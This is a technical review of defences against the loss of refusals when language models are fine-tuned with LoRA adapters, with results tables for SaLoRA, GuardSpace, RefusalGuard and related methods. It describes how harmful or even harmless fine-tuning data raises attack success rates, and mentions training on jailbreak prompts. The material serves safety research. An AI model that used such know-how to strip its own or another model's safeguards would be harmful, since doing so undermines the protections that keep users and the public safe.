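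One test used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples, with rank-16 adapters on all four attention matrices. LoRA raised the ASR from 2.69% to 60.58%, and CSULoRA lowered it to 1.73%. The average score on IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed instructions, rose from 73.57% to 82.96% with LoRA and fell to 79.20% after the correction, keeping 60% of the gain. Safe LoRA didn't lower the ASR in this test, though it worked well on a Gemma model.

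At these rates, the corrected model answered nine of AdvBench's 520 harmful prompts and the original model answered 14. That gap is too small to show that the corrected model is safer. The experiment used a list of refusal phrases to judge responses and did not test for over-refusal.

### Removing parts of the adapter: SPLoRA

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach. Its method, SPLoRA, deletes the updates that differ most from their projections and leaves the others unchanged. Where an update is deleted, the matrix returns to the aligned model's weights.

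To rank the updates, SPLoRA projects each one with Safe LoRA's exact formula and measures the distance d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖, where P is the projection matrix. It then computes

score = (s_max − s_min) / IQR × (d − mean distance)

where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest distances within the interquartile range, and IQR is the width of that range, which contains the middle half of the distances. By default, the method deletes the ten updates with the highest scores.

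If the mean and range in the formula come from all the adapted matrices, as the paper's definitions suggest, they are the same for every update, so ranking by the score gives the same order as ranking by d alone. The exact projection is again a problem because Llama-2-7B's attention matrices are square. If V is invertible, P is the identity and every distance is zero. The distances that Ao and colleagues measured must have come from a singular V, rounding errors or code that differs from the formula.

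SPLoRA was tested on rank-8 adapters for all four attention matrices of Llama-2-7B-Chat, trained on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. It lowered the attack success rate from 25.32% to 6.92%, compared with 5.22% for the original model. Rouge-1 barely changed, from 31.04% to 30.86%.

Another of their experiments helps explain why Safe LoRA works. They selected updates with the same score but replaced each one with its projection instead of deleting it. For Llama-2, this gave an ASR of 6.73%, almost the same as deletion. On the other three models they trained on this mixture, deletion gave both a lower ASR and a higher Rouge-1 than projection:

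| Model | ASR, projected | ASR, deleted | Rouge-1, projected | Rouge-1, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6.73% | 6.92% | 31.12% | 30.86% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 6.23% | 5.73% | 30.46% | 31.12% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 9.07% | 8.85% | 36.91% | 37.82% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 29.65% | 25.64% | 33.34% | 34.32% |

Deleting the part of the update that projection keeps generally did not make the model less safe or worse at summarizing. This supports the idea that much of the benefit comes from making a few updates smaller, and that the directions in V matter less for the correction itself. They may still matter for choosing which updates to correct.

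The number of deletions had a less regular effect. Deleting 5, 10, 15 and 20 updates from the Llama-2 adapter gave ASRs of 7.93%, 6.92%, 7.56% and 8.62%. The rate rose after ten deletions, even though deleting all the updates would restore the original model and its ASR of 5.22%. Some updates may partly cancel the harm from others, or the rise could be noise. Ten deletions also gave the highest Rouge-1, so ten looks well suited to this test but may not suit another model.

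Ao and colleagues also report that their method makes the model about 12% faster. They compared the pruned model with the original, which has no adapter, and pruning an adapter can't make a model faster than having none. The speedup probably came from the fine-tuned model writing shorter answers. A developer who merges the adapter into the model's weights gains no speed from pruning it.

*S3LoRA* (2025) uses another rule for choosing what to delete. It scores updates by how concentrated they are, on the assumption that concentrated updates are more likely to be unsafe.

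### Blending in a safety adapter: SafeMERGE

The corrections so far can only shrink, rescale or remove what the task adapter learned. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) instead train a safety adapter on harmful requests paired with safe responses, and mix it into the task adapter where the two seem to conflict.

SafeMERGE chooses the matrices with the same similarity as Safe LoRA, using the fast version of C. Where the similarity is below the threshold, it replaces the task adapter's update with

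w × (task update) + (1 − w) × (safety update)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. The other updates stay the same. Suppose the task update is diag(0.1, 0.4), as before, the safety update is diag(0.2, −0.1) and w is 0.8. The merged update is diag(0.12, 0.30). It keeps three-quarters of the entry that Safe LoRA would have deleted, and the safety adapter, rather than V, determines the direction of the correction.

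In one test, Djuhera and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmless data, the GSM8K maths problems, with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. The harmfulness rate on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, rose from 11.3% to 28.3%, as judged by Llama Guard 3. Merging 29 of the 64 updates lowered it to 8.8%. Accuracy on the maths problems was 73.80% for the original model, 78.24% after fine-tuning and 78.50% after merging, so the correction did not measurably reduce accuracy on this task.

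The merged model was safer than the original, so the method does more than restore lost refusals. The safety adapter adds training that the original model never had. On its own, it lowered the harmfulness rate to between 6.3% and 8.9%, depending on the number of training examples. Part of SafeMERGE's advantage over Safe LoRA therefore comes from access to safety data, which Safe LoRA doesn't need. A fairer comparison would be with a task adapter trained with the same safety examples mixed in. Djuhera and colleagues tested one with 2,500 examples, and it had a harmfulness rate of 12.5% and an accuracy of 77.40%.

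The way the settings were chosen may make SafeMERGE look somewhat better than it would on a new task. Djuhera and colleagues chose the safety adapter with the lowest harmfulness, and they compared thresholds and weights on GSM8K and DirectHarm, the same tests used for the main result. Their best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, and their best weights for the task adapter were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. These are reasonable starting points, but a developer should choose the final values on one set of harmful prompts and measure the result on another.

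They also tested choosing updates by distance instead of cosine similarity, which is relevant to SPLoRA's design. With the distance rule, the Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K fell to 42.10%, and its harmfulness rate was 17.4%, about twice as high as with cosine similarity. Distance grows with the size of an update, so this rule can select the updates that contribute most to the task. Ao and colleagues found the opposite, and their distance score beat Safe LoRA's cosine similarity on both safety and summaries. The two experiments use different data and treat the selected updates differently, so neither rule is clearly better in general.

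Djuhera and colleagues point out that a developer can train the safety adapter once and reuse it for every task adapter on the same model. That makes SafeMERGE practical for a team that maintains many adapters.

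## Constraining the adapter during training

A developer who hasn't trained the adapter yet can restrict it during training instead of correcting it afterwards. This gives the optimizer a chance to learn the task another way when it can't use a blocked direction. In the papers that propose them, these methods preserve many more refusals than ordinary LoRA, usually with little loss of task accuracy. But they differ in which directions they block, and two of their formulas can't work exactly as written.

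### Keeping the inside or the outside

Safe LoRA keeps the part of an update that lies inside the alignment difference V. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea during training by penalizing the part outside V. SaLoRA, GuardSpace, AlignGuard-LoRA and RefusalGuard do the opposite by looking for directions that the model uses to handle harmful prompts and keeping the adapter out of them.

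Keeping only the part of the adapter's update that lies along the directions of alignment training assumes that most of the danger lies outside those directions. Removing that part and keeping the rest assumes that refusal already works and the adapter can only disturb it.

Suppose that refusal depends on one output direction of a matrix, and that alignment training changed only that direction. Safe LoRA would let the adapter change only that direction, while SaLoRA would prevent the adapter from changing it. Both could still help on a real model, because Safe LoRA's V comes from weights and SaLoRA's directions come from activations, so the two subspaces may barely overlap. Both methods also limit how far the adapter can move the model, which tends to preserve refusals regardless of the directions used.

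### AsFT: a penalty on leaving the alignment directions

AsFT adds one term to the training loss:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²

Here C is V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, the matrix from Safe LoRA's exact formula, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs both the base and aligned models, but no harmful prompts.

Yang and colleagues based the penalty on an experiment with three chat models. They moved each model's weights along V and along the direction of harmful fine-tuning, and measured how far the weights could move before safety broke down. The weights could move 13 times as far along V as along the harmful direction in Llama-2-7B, 44 times as far in Qwen-2-7B and 67 times as far in Gemma-2-9B. The harmful direction was also almost exactly perpendicular to V, so they treat everything perpendicular to V as potentially harmful.

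That last step is weak. In a space with this many dimensions, almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and the paper's random directions had a cosine similarity with V of only about 0.0085. Earlier work that the paper builds on found that models stay safe after moderate movement in random directions, so many directions perpendicular to V may be harmless.

The formula also has the same problem as Safe LoRA's exact version. For Llama-2-7B's query and value matrices, C should normally be the identity matrix, which would make the penalty zero and AsFT identical to LoRA. AsFT's results on that model differ greatly from LoRA's, so the code probably doesn't compute the formula as written.

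One possible explanation is Safe LoRA's faster matrix, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖. If its entries are small, (I − C)ΔW is close to ΔW, and the penalty mostly limits the overall size of the update. Small entries would also explain why harmfulness stayed high at every λ when Yang and colleagues penalized CΔW instead, since CΔW would be tiny. Training with the plain penalty λ‖ΔW‖² would show whether V matters at all.

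The main tests used rank-8 adapters trained on 1,000 examples, 10% of which were harmful. Averaged over four tasks, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmfulness rate was 35.5% with LoRA, 14.5% with Safe LoRA and 6.9% with AsFT. The average task scores were 63.1%, 62.2% and 65.6%, in the same order. The only task reported with harmless data was classifying news articles, where AsFT had almost no harm to prevent because the harmfulness rate was only 2.4% with LoRA, compared with 1.6% with AsFT.

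A developer without the base model can use harmful examples to find a harmful direction and penalize movement along it. On the news task, averaged over five dataset sizes, this variant of AsFT had a harmfulness rate of about 9%, compared with 14.8% for LoRA and 3.2% for standard AsFT.

### SaLoRA: why harmless data disturbs refusal

*SaLoRA* tests how LoRA changes a model's activations by training a linear classifier on those of Llama-2-7B-Chat to separate harmful prompts with safe responses from harmless text. On LoRA-tuned versions of the model, the same classifier's accuracy drops by more than 10% at every layer. The paper concludes that fine-tuning changes the features that normally trigger a refusal. The result is consistent with that explanation, but because the classifier was not retrained, its accuracy could also drop if the features had shifted but still separated harmful from harmless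 text.

The paper's one proposition gives a reason why harmless data could cause the change. Let X contain a layer's inputs on harmless training prompts, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The gradient for the update ΔW is then GXᵀ. Let W_S be the part of the weights that carries safety. The proposition assumes that harmless prompts also activate this part, so that ‖W_SX‖ is greater than some positive number γ. Then

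‖W_S(GXᵀ)ᵀ‖ = ‖W_SXGᵀ‖ ≥ σ_min(G)‖W_SX‖ > γσ_min(G)

where σ_min(G) is the smallest singular value of G. If it is above zero, the gradient overlaps with the safety weights, and a training step moves them.

Suppose a layer's input has two entries and the second signals harm. A harmless prompt might produce (1, 0.2), because the signal is rarely exactly zero. If the gradient at the output is 0.5, the gradient for the two weights is (0.5, 0.1). Training therefore also changes the weight on the harm signal, by a fifth as much as the other weight.

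The proposition is weaker than the paper's argument requires. The lower bound is zero if G has a zero singular value, which can happen when some token's output doesn't affect the loss. The proposition shows that the gradient overlaps with the safety weights, but not that the overlap weakens refusals. The argument doesn't depend on low rank, so it applies equally to full fine-tuning. The method also doesn't follow directly from the proof, because W_S acts on the layer's inputs, while SaLoRA's safety module acts on the adapter's outputs.

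### SaLoRA: the module and its starting values

SaLoRA builds the safety module once for each adapted matrix W, before training:

1. Run a few hundred harmful prompts with safe responses through the aligned model and collect the inputs X_h to W.
2. Compute the outputs WX_h and their singular value decomposition, and keep the 32 leading output directions as the columns of a matrix U.
3. Set C = I − UUᵀ, which removes everything along those directions, and never train it.

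The layer then computes W′x + CBAx, where W′ is a slightly adjusted copy of W. The module restricts the adapter on every input, harmful or not.

The 32 directions are those in which harmful prompts produce the largest outputs. SaLoRA doesn't compare them with the directions for harmless prompts, so some may be directions in which all text produces large outputs. Blocking those could make a task harder to learn without protecting refusals.

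The module also changes the adapter's gradients and slows learning. To compensate, SaLoRA starts both A and B from values that suit the task. It takes the singular value decomposition of W and keeps the r largest singular values, in a diagonal matrix S_r, with their output directions U_r and input directions V_r. From examples of the new task it also computes U_t, the leading directions of W's outputs. The starting values are

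B₀ = U_tU_tᵀU_r√S_r and A₀ = √S_rV_rᵀ

The adapter therefore starts with a strong part of the original matrix, limited to outputs that the task uses. Because BA no longer starts at zero, SaLoRA sets W′ = W − CB₀A₀ so that the model initially behaves as before. With LoRA's usual starting values instead, SaLoRA did worse than LoRA on commonsense reasoning.

### SaLoRA's results

The main safety test trained four chat models on Alpaca for one epoch. The team built the module from 70% of AdvBench and tested on the remaining 30%, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. These are the harmfulness rates at rank 16:

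| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA prevented most of the damage to the three Llama models. Mistral became safer than it was before fine-tuning. Preservation alone can't explain this, since a perfectly preserved model would have stayed at 47.8%. The team speculates that training weakened Mistral's other features, making its safety features relatively stronger.

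The test prompts and the prompts used to build the module both come from AdvBench, whose prompts resemble one another. A developer should therefore test SaLoRA on harmful prompts from a different source. The Safe LoRA figures may also understate how well that method works, because the team used a threshold of 0.35 and the best threshold varies between models.

The paper gives no task score for Alpaca, only for a separate run on 15,000 commonsense questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat. At rank 16, LoRA averaged 59.2% accuracy over eight tests with a harmfulness rate of 7.8%, while SaLoRA averaged 62.9% with a harmfulness rate of 0.0%. At rank 32, LoRA averaged 60.5% with a harmfulness rate of 5.8%, and SaLoRA averaged 62.3% with a harmfulness rate of 1.4%.

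Much of the gain in accuracy comes from one test, HellaSwag, where LoRA scored only 31.1% at rank 32 and SaLoRA scored 47.6%. Guessing would score 25%, so a problem specific to this test may have lowered LoRA's score. On the other seven tests, SaLoRA scored slightly lower than LoRA on average at rank 32. The results support the claim that SaLoRA loses little accuracy, but not that it generally learns better than LoRA.

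Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce SaLoRA for their comparison but left it out because it did worse than every other baseline. Their training data usually contained 10% harmful examples, whereas SaLoRA's own experiments used only harmless data. The method may not carry over to training data that includes harmful examples.

### GuardSpace: an adapter that ignores harmful inputs

GuardSpace (Zhang et al.) restricts the adapter's inputs, whereas SaLoRA restricts its outputs. GuardSpace collects the inputs X that a matrix W receives when the aligned model processes harmful prompts, and computes K = XXᵀ, which is large along the directions where those inputs have large components.

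GuardSpace first splits the weights. It takes the singular value decomposition of WK and multiplies by K⁻¹ to recover W as a sum of pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀK⁻¹ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀK⁻¹ + …

Pieces with large singular values contribute most on harmful prompts, so GuardSpace freezes them. It builds the adapter's starting values A₀ and B₀ from the 128 pieces with the smallest singular values, which it treats as irrelevant to safety. If K has no inverse, GuardSpace adds a small amount to its diagonal.

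It then builds a null-space projector. An eigenvector of K with an eigenvalue of zero is a direction that none of the harmful inputs use. With these eigenvectors as the columns of Q, the projector is P = QQᵀ, and the layer computes

W′x + BAPx, with W′ = W − B₀A₀P

The projection P maps each harmful input x in the sample to zero, so the adapter adds nothing for those inputs, however training changes it. For example, if all harmful inputs lay along (1, 1), P would map (2, 2) to zero and (3, 1) to (1, −1), so the adapter could respond only to (3, 1).

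The guarantee extends through the whole model. If the first adapted layer's output doesn't change, the next layer receives the same input, so its output doesn't change either, and the same holds for every later layer. For a sampled prompt, the fine-tuned model therefore gives the first token of its response the same probabilities as the original model does. Later tokens in the response create new layer inputs, which the projector covers only if they resemble the sampled ones.

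But a projector built this way would usually be zero. GuardSpace uses 520 prompts by default. Even at eight tokens each, these give 4,160 input vectors, more than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B's inputs, so K would normally have no zero eigenvalues and the adapter could learn nothing. The code presumably counts very small eigenvalues as zero. In that case, the adapter's effect on harmful prompts is small instead of zero, and the paper doesn't specify the cutoff.

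### GuardSpace's results

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples from GSM8K, with and without 10% harmful data. Before this training, the model had a harmfulness rate of 2.4% and an accuracy of 13.8%.

| Method | Harmfulness, harmless data | Accuracy, harmless data | Harmfulness, 10% harmful | Accuracy, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8% | 24.6% | 56.0% | 23.8% |
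| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 24.6% | 36.0% | 23.6% |
| AsFT | 2.4% | 23.2% | 14.4% | 26.0% |
| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 26.0% | 3.6% | 28.0% |

When trained on harmless data, AsFT and GuardSpace both kept harmfulness near its original level. GuardSpace had a clear advantage only when the data included harmful examples. Its higher accuracy may come partly from the size of its adapter, because it trained 128 components per matrix while the other methods used rank 8.

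Removing one part of GuardSpace at a time shows that the projector provides nearly all of the protection. Without it, the harmfulness rate on the mixed data was 52.0%, almost as high as with LoRA. With the projector but without the special starting values, the rate was 5.2%, and accuracy fell from 28.0% to 26.2%. Training the supposedly safety-irrelevant pieces without a projector was enough to remove most refusals, so the split alone doesn't identify pieces that are safe to train.

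The projector also needs enough harmful prompts. With 120, the harmfulness rate was 24.8%, and with more than 220 it settled between about 4% and 6%. Projectors built from three prompt collections all worked better than AsFT. For the main experiment, the paper names RealToxicityPrompts as the source for the projector, but its citation and download link lead to SORRY-Bench, a different dataset.

Results on other models were mixed. On Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GuardSpace lowered harmfulness from 30.0% with LoRA to 3.2% and lost one point of accuracy. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, it lowered harmfulness from 50.0% to 2.8%, but accuracy fell from 77.2% before fine-tuning to 70.2%. Mixing about ten safety examples into the Gemma training data also gave 2.8% harmfulness, with 76.2% accuracy. On Llama-2, the same addition left harmfulness at 17.6%. Adding a few safety examples therefore isn't a reliable substitute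 for GuardSpace, but it takes little effort to try.

### AlignGuard-LoRA: a penalty weighted by sensitivity

SaLoRA and GuardSpace block some directions completely and leave the others free. *AlignGuard-LoRA* (Das, Borah and colleagues, 2025) instead makes movement more expensive where the model is more sensitive. It measures sensitivity with Fisher information, which for a single weight wᵢ is

Fᵢ = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂wᵢ)²

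where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to response y after prompt x. A high value means that a small change in the weight would noticeably change the probabilities.

The method separates the safety-sensitive part of the update, ΔW_A, from the rest and adds the penalty λ‖F^½ΔW_A‖² to the task loss. If we treat each weight separately, this penalty is λ times the sum of Fᵢ(Δwᵢ)². Moving a weight with a Fisher value of 100 by 0.01 adds the same penalty as moving a weight with a value of 1 by 0.1. A second kind of penalty discourages overlap between the safety part and the task part.

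AlignGuard-LoRA doesn't need the base model, but it does need examples for estimating F. Harmful prompts paired with refusals identify the weights that refusals depend on, while using ordinary text would mostly protect general fluency. Because the penalty squares each change, it also discourages changes that would strengthen refusals. A later section covers how the method did in another group's comparison.

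### RefusalGuard: a penalty on hidden states

*RefusalGuard* applies its penalty to activations instead of weights. It doesn't use LoRA. It builds on representation fine-tuning (ReFT), which freezes the whole model and learns low-rank edits to a token's running vector h at chosen layers and positions. Before training, RefusalGuard finds a few directions in each edited layer of the aligned model that are linked to refusal, and builds the projection matrix P_ref onto them. The loss is

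loss = task loss + λ Σ ‖P_ref(h̃ − h)‖²

where h̃ is the vector after the edit. The sum runs over the edited layers, and within each layer the penalty is an average over the edited tokens. The method needs prompts for finding the refusal directions, though the paper doesn't give their number, and it needs no base model.

The penalty has two limitations. RefusalGuard computes it on the task's training examples, so protection on harmful prompts depends on the edits behaving similarly on those prompts. The penalty also measures only the change each edit makes in its own layer, but an edit in an early layer can lie outside the refusal directions and still alter the refusal signal several layers later.

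These results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with attack success rates (ASR) measured on AdvBench. Accuracy is for the training task, except in the last row, where it is for GSM8K.

| Training data | ASR, LoRA | ASR, RefusalGuard | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA (medical questions) | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |
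| 10 harmful examples | 70.5% | 0.9% | 76.0% | 67.0% |

RefusalGuard lost about two points of accuracy on the harmless tasks but kept far more refusals than LoRA. The penalty seems to cause the improvement, because in a separate experiment the same edits without it (penalty weight λ = 0) gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 41%, with a task score of 78.1%. Raising λ to 0.1 lowered the ASR to 12% and the task score to 77.2%. At 0.5, the ASR was 7% and the task score 74.9%.

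Another of the paper's measures casts doubt on the size of the benefit. After training on GSM8K, 24% of RefusalGuard's responses to AdvBench were rated at or near the maximum for harmfulness, compared with 42% for LoRA. Yet 96.5% of RefusalGuard's responses counted as refusals, so at least a fifth must have counted as both refusals and severely harmful. The model may often have refused and then helped anyway, or one of the two scores may be unreliable. A developer should read a sample of responses before trusting the low ASR.

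### What the methods require

| Method | Extra data | Base model | Main extra cost | New settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsFT | None | Yes | A fixed matrix for each adapted matrix | λ |
| SaLoRA | Harmful prompts with safe responses | No | A fixed matrix for each adapted matrix, twice the adapter storage | Number of blocked directions |
| GuardSpace | More than 200 harmful prompts | No | A projector for each adapted matrix | Number of components, eigenvalue cutoff |
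| AlignGuard-LoRA | Examples for estimating sensitivity | No | Fisher estimates | Strength of each penalty |
| RefusalGuard | Prompts for finding refusal directions | No | Edits that run with the model | λ, number of directions, layers, size of edits |

AsFT is the easiest to set up when the base model is available. Yang and colleagues found that any λ from 0.1 to 10 worked well, so λ may need little tuning. Without a base model, a developer has to use AsFT's weaker variant or another method.

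For the other methods, developers can easily get a few hundred harmful prompts from public test sets. But they can't check the result with the same prompts they used to build the restriction. The prompts should also cover the harms and languages that matter for the product, because the restriction doesn't protect directions that are missing from the sample.

The fixed matrix for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has as many entries as the weight matrix itself. Storing one for each query and value matrix in all 32 layers of Llama-2-7B takes about 2 GB at 16 bits per entry. SaLoRA can avoid most of this memory use by storing U, which has only 32 columns, instead of C, and computing CBAx as BAx − U(UᵀBAx).

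SaLoRA adds little training time. On Alpaca, preparing the module and starting values took about seven minutes, and training took 2.98 hours, compared with 2.95 for LoRA. A developer can merge the finished update from SaLoRA, GuardSpace or AsFT into the model's weights, as with ordinary LoRA. RefusalGuard's edits apply only at chosen token positions, so they can't be merged this way, and the serving software has to support them.

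## Whether safety can be separated from useful learning in weight space

Projection can restore refusals without harming task performance only if refusals and the task depend on different directions in a model's weights. The most thorough test so far found no such division in the alignment difference V. Another study found that LoRA can add refusals with an update that barely overlaps with the model's main directions. The two results are compatible, but neither explains why projection methods often work. These methods may work mainly by making the update smaller.

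### Measuring overlap

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) used base and aligned versions of five models (Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B, and Qwen-2.5 at 1.5B, 3B and 7B). For each weight matrix, they computed V, took its k leading output directions as the columns of a matrix U, and formed the projection matrix P = UUᵀ. Because U keeps only a fraction of the directions, P isn't the identity matrix, which avoids the problem with Safe LoRA's exact formula. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each aligned model, rather than training low-rank adapters, and split the update ΔW into PΔW, the part inside the subspace, and (I − P)ΔW, the part outside.

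The energy-kept ratio is the share of an update's squared norm that lies inside the subspace:

‖PΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

In the earlier example, the update (3, 1) projects to (2, 2) on the line through (1, 1). The update's squared norm is 10 and the projection's is 8, so the ratio is 80%.

To compare two updates with each other, they took the leading output directions that hold a chosen share of each update's squared norm. With k₁ directions as the columns of Q₁ and k₂ as the columns of Q₂, the overlap is

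‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Two random subspaces with dimensions k₁ and k₂ in a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, so an overlap of 0.1 between two 400-dimensional subspaces of a 4,000-dimensional space is no more than we would expect by chance.

Any projection shrinks an update, which usually weakens all of its effects. To control for this, Ponkshe and colleagues repeated each projection with two random subspaces of the same size. One used k random singular directions of V, and the other used directions from a random matrix.

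### V's leading directions amplify both learning and harm

They trained each aligned model separately on 20,000 maths problems and on 4,000 harmful questions with compliant answers. They measured learning by accuracy on GSM8K, and harm by the average score from 1 to 5 that GPT-4o-mini gave the models' AdvBench responses.

The energy-kept ratio was about the same for the useful and harmful updates, and about the same for V's leading directions as for random ones. Neither kind of update was concentrated in the supposed safety subspace.

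The projected models' behavior did depend on which directions were kept. For models that kept only the part of the update inside a quarter of the directions, the table gives the share of the full update's effect that remained, calculated from the paper's scores.

| Model | Accuracy gain, V's leading directions | Accuracy gain, random directions | Harm increase, V's leading directions | Harm increase, random directions |
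|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |

V's leading directions preserved more of the harm than random directions in all five models, and more of the learning in four of them. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change along these directions has a large effect, good or bad.

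This is a problem for Safe LoRA and AsFT, which keep the part of an update that lies along V. Keeping a quarter of V's directions lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score from 3.41 to 2.34, but keeping a random quarter lowered it to 1.91. The aligned model scored 1.74 before fine-tuning.

V's advantage over random directions was also larger for harm than for learning in every model, which hints that V has a special connection to safety after all. The evidence is weak, though, because the paper rounds accuracy to whole percentage points, and one point is 14% of Qwen-2.5-7B's accuracy gain.

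### Removing those directions from a mixed update

In a more realistic test, 20% of the training examples were harmful and the rest were maths problems. Ponkshe and colleagues removed V's leading directions from the update to see whether the harmfulness would disappear before the useful learning did, but accuracy and harmfulness fell together. Removing V's directions also reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did, while reducing harmfulness by a similar amount.

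The paper plots these results, but its tables for the mixed data seem to cover the opposite operation, keeping V's leading directions, because the captions describe it that way and accuracy rises as the share of directions grows. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 47% to 60% and the harmfulness score from 1.55 to 2.16. Keeping a quarter of V's directions gave 53% and 1.65, while keeping a random quarter gave 50% and 1.64.

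Projection doesn't always reduce accuracy gains and added harm in proportion. The projected Qwen-2.5-1.5B model kept 46% of the accuracy gain but 16% of the increase in harm. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the same projection kept 14% of the accuracy gain and 38% of the increase in harm. A developer who tested only the smaller model might conclude that projection removes harm selectively.

Some of the harmfulness scores for the mixed data may be copying errors. With random directions, three of the five scores for Llama-2-7B (1.77, 1.91 and 2.15) are identical to those from training on harmful data alone, and so are three scores for Qwen-2.5-7B. Two different training sets are unlikely to produce this many identical scores.

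Other checks support the main finding. Projecting one layer at a time in Qwen-2.5-1.5B didn't separate learning from harm in any of the ten layers tested. In the two smaller Qwen models, projection left general knowledge steady, and the refusal rate on harmless XSTest prompts stayed between about 3% and 6%, so neither lost ability nor over-refusal explains the drop in harmfulness scores.

### Comparing the updates and the activations

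A safety subspace might still exist outside V's leading directions. Alignment and harmful fine-tuning have opposite effects on refusals, so if both act on the same directions, their updates should overlap more with each other than with a maths update. In every layer of every model, however, a different pair overlapped most, usually the maths and harmful updates.

That may have a simpler explanation. The maths and harmful updates both started from the aligned model and used the same training settings, while V came from the developer's much longer training. The shared starting point could make the two fine-tuning updates similar regardless of their data.

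Ponkshe and colleagues also trained base models on safe answers, to get an update more specific to safety than V. This update overlapped more with the maths update than with the harmful one. But the training did not make the models very safe. It lowered Llama-2-7B's harmfulness score only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for Meta's chat model, so the update may be weak evidence about strong refusals. A Llama-3.2-1B model that they made safer with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, showed the same pattern.

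All the pairs overlapped more than expected by chance. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's linear model assumes that the old and new tasks use perpendicular directions, and these updates don't meet that assumption exactly.

The last experiment compared the final token's activations at each layer for 5,000 maths prompts and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful sets. The activations for maths and harmful prompts occupied overlapping subspaces, and in some cases they overlapped more than the activations for the two harmful sets did with each other.

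A model can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones even when their subspaces overlap. Suppose harmless prompts produce the vectors (1, −1) and (2, −1), and harmful prompts produce (1, 1) and (2, 1). Each pair spans the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, but the sign of the second entry still separates the groups. Weng and colleagues separated harmful from harmless prompts with linear classifiers.

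Ponkshe and colleagues accept that changing activations along a single direction can control refusal in a particular model. They claim that no subspace holds only safety and keeps doing so as the weights change. The experiments support this for V, but they don't rule out that another method could find such a subspace.

### Adding refusals with LoRA

In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked whether a developer can add refusals without reducing a model's other abilities. They trained instruction-following models on about 4,000 jailbreaks (harmful prompts written to get around refusals), each paired with a safe response. They compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same data, and with full fine-tuning on that data plus 12,000 general instructions.

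The attack success rates (ASR) below are the share of responses that Llama Guard 2 judged unsafe on two sets of test prompts. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and MATH-500 is a set of competition maths problems.

| Model and training | ASR, WildJailbreak | ASR, SALAD-Bench | MT-Bench | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 18.30% | 24.62% | 7.43 | 54.48% | 45.8% |
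| Full, refusals only | 0.05% | 0.02% | 6.06 | 9.34% | 32.6% |
| Full, mixed data | 15.30% | 3.22% | 7.10 | 63.41% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, refusals only | 0.45% | 0.24% | 7.31 | 53.49% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.05% | 34.46% | 7.65 | 70.43% | 71.2% |
| Full, refusals only | 0.05% | 0.08% | 6.64 | 67.22% | 60.4% |
| Full, mixed data | 16.25% | 2.06% | 6.80 | 68.84% | 61.4% |
| LoRA, refusals only | 7.80% | 1.24% | 7.64 | 69.47% | 70.2% |

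LoRA made both models much safer with little loss elsewhere. Mistral-7B lost more, as its MMLU score fell from 56.81% to 53.36%. Coding ability barely changed in any of the three models.

The fully fine-tuned Llama model scored 9.34% on MMLU. Guessing would score about 25%, so the model must often have failed to choose an answer, and its low score doesn't mean it forgot the subjects. Mou and colleagues read some of the responses and found that the model often refused harmless requests. Full fine-tuning therefore did badly partly because it caused over-refusal, which none of the study's tests measures directly.

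### Why the safety adapter overlaps so little

Mou and colleagues attribute LoRA's advantage to the low overlap between its updates and the leading input directions of the original weights. For each weight matrix, they computed the cosine similarity between each of the update's eight leading input directions and each of the original matrix's eight. The largest of these 64 similarities was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning. LoRA's updates were larger than those from full fine-tuning in most layers, so their low overlap isn't a result of small size.

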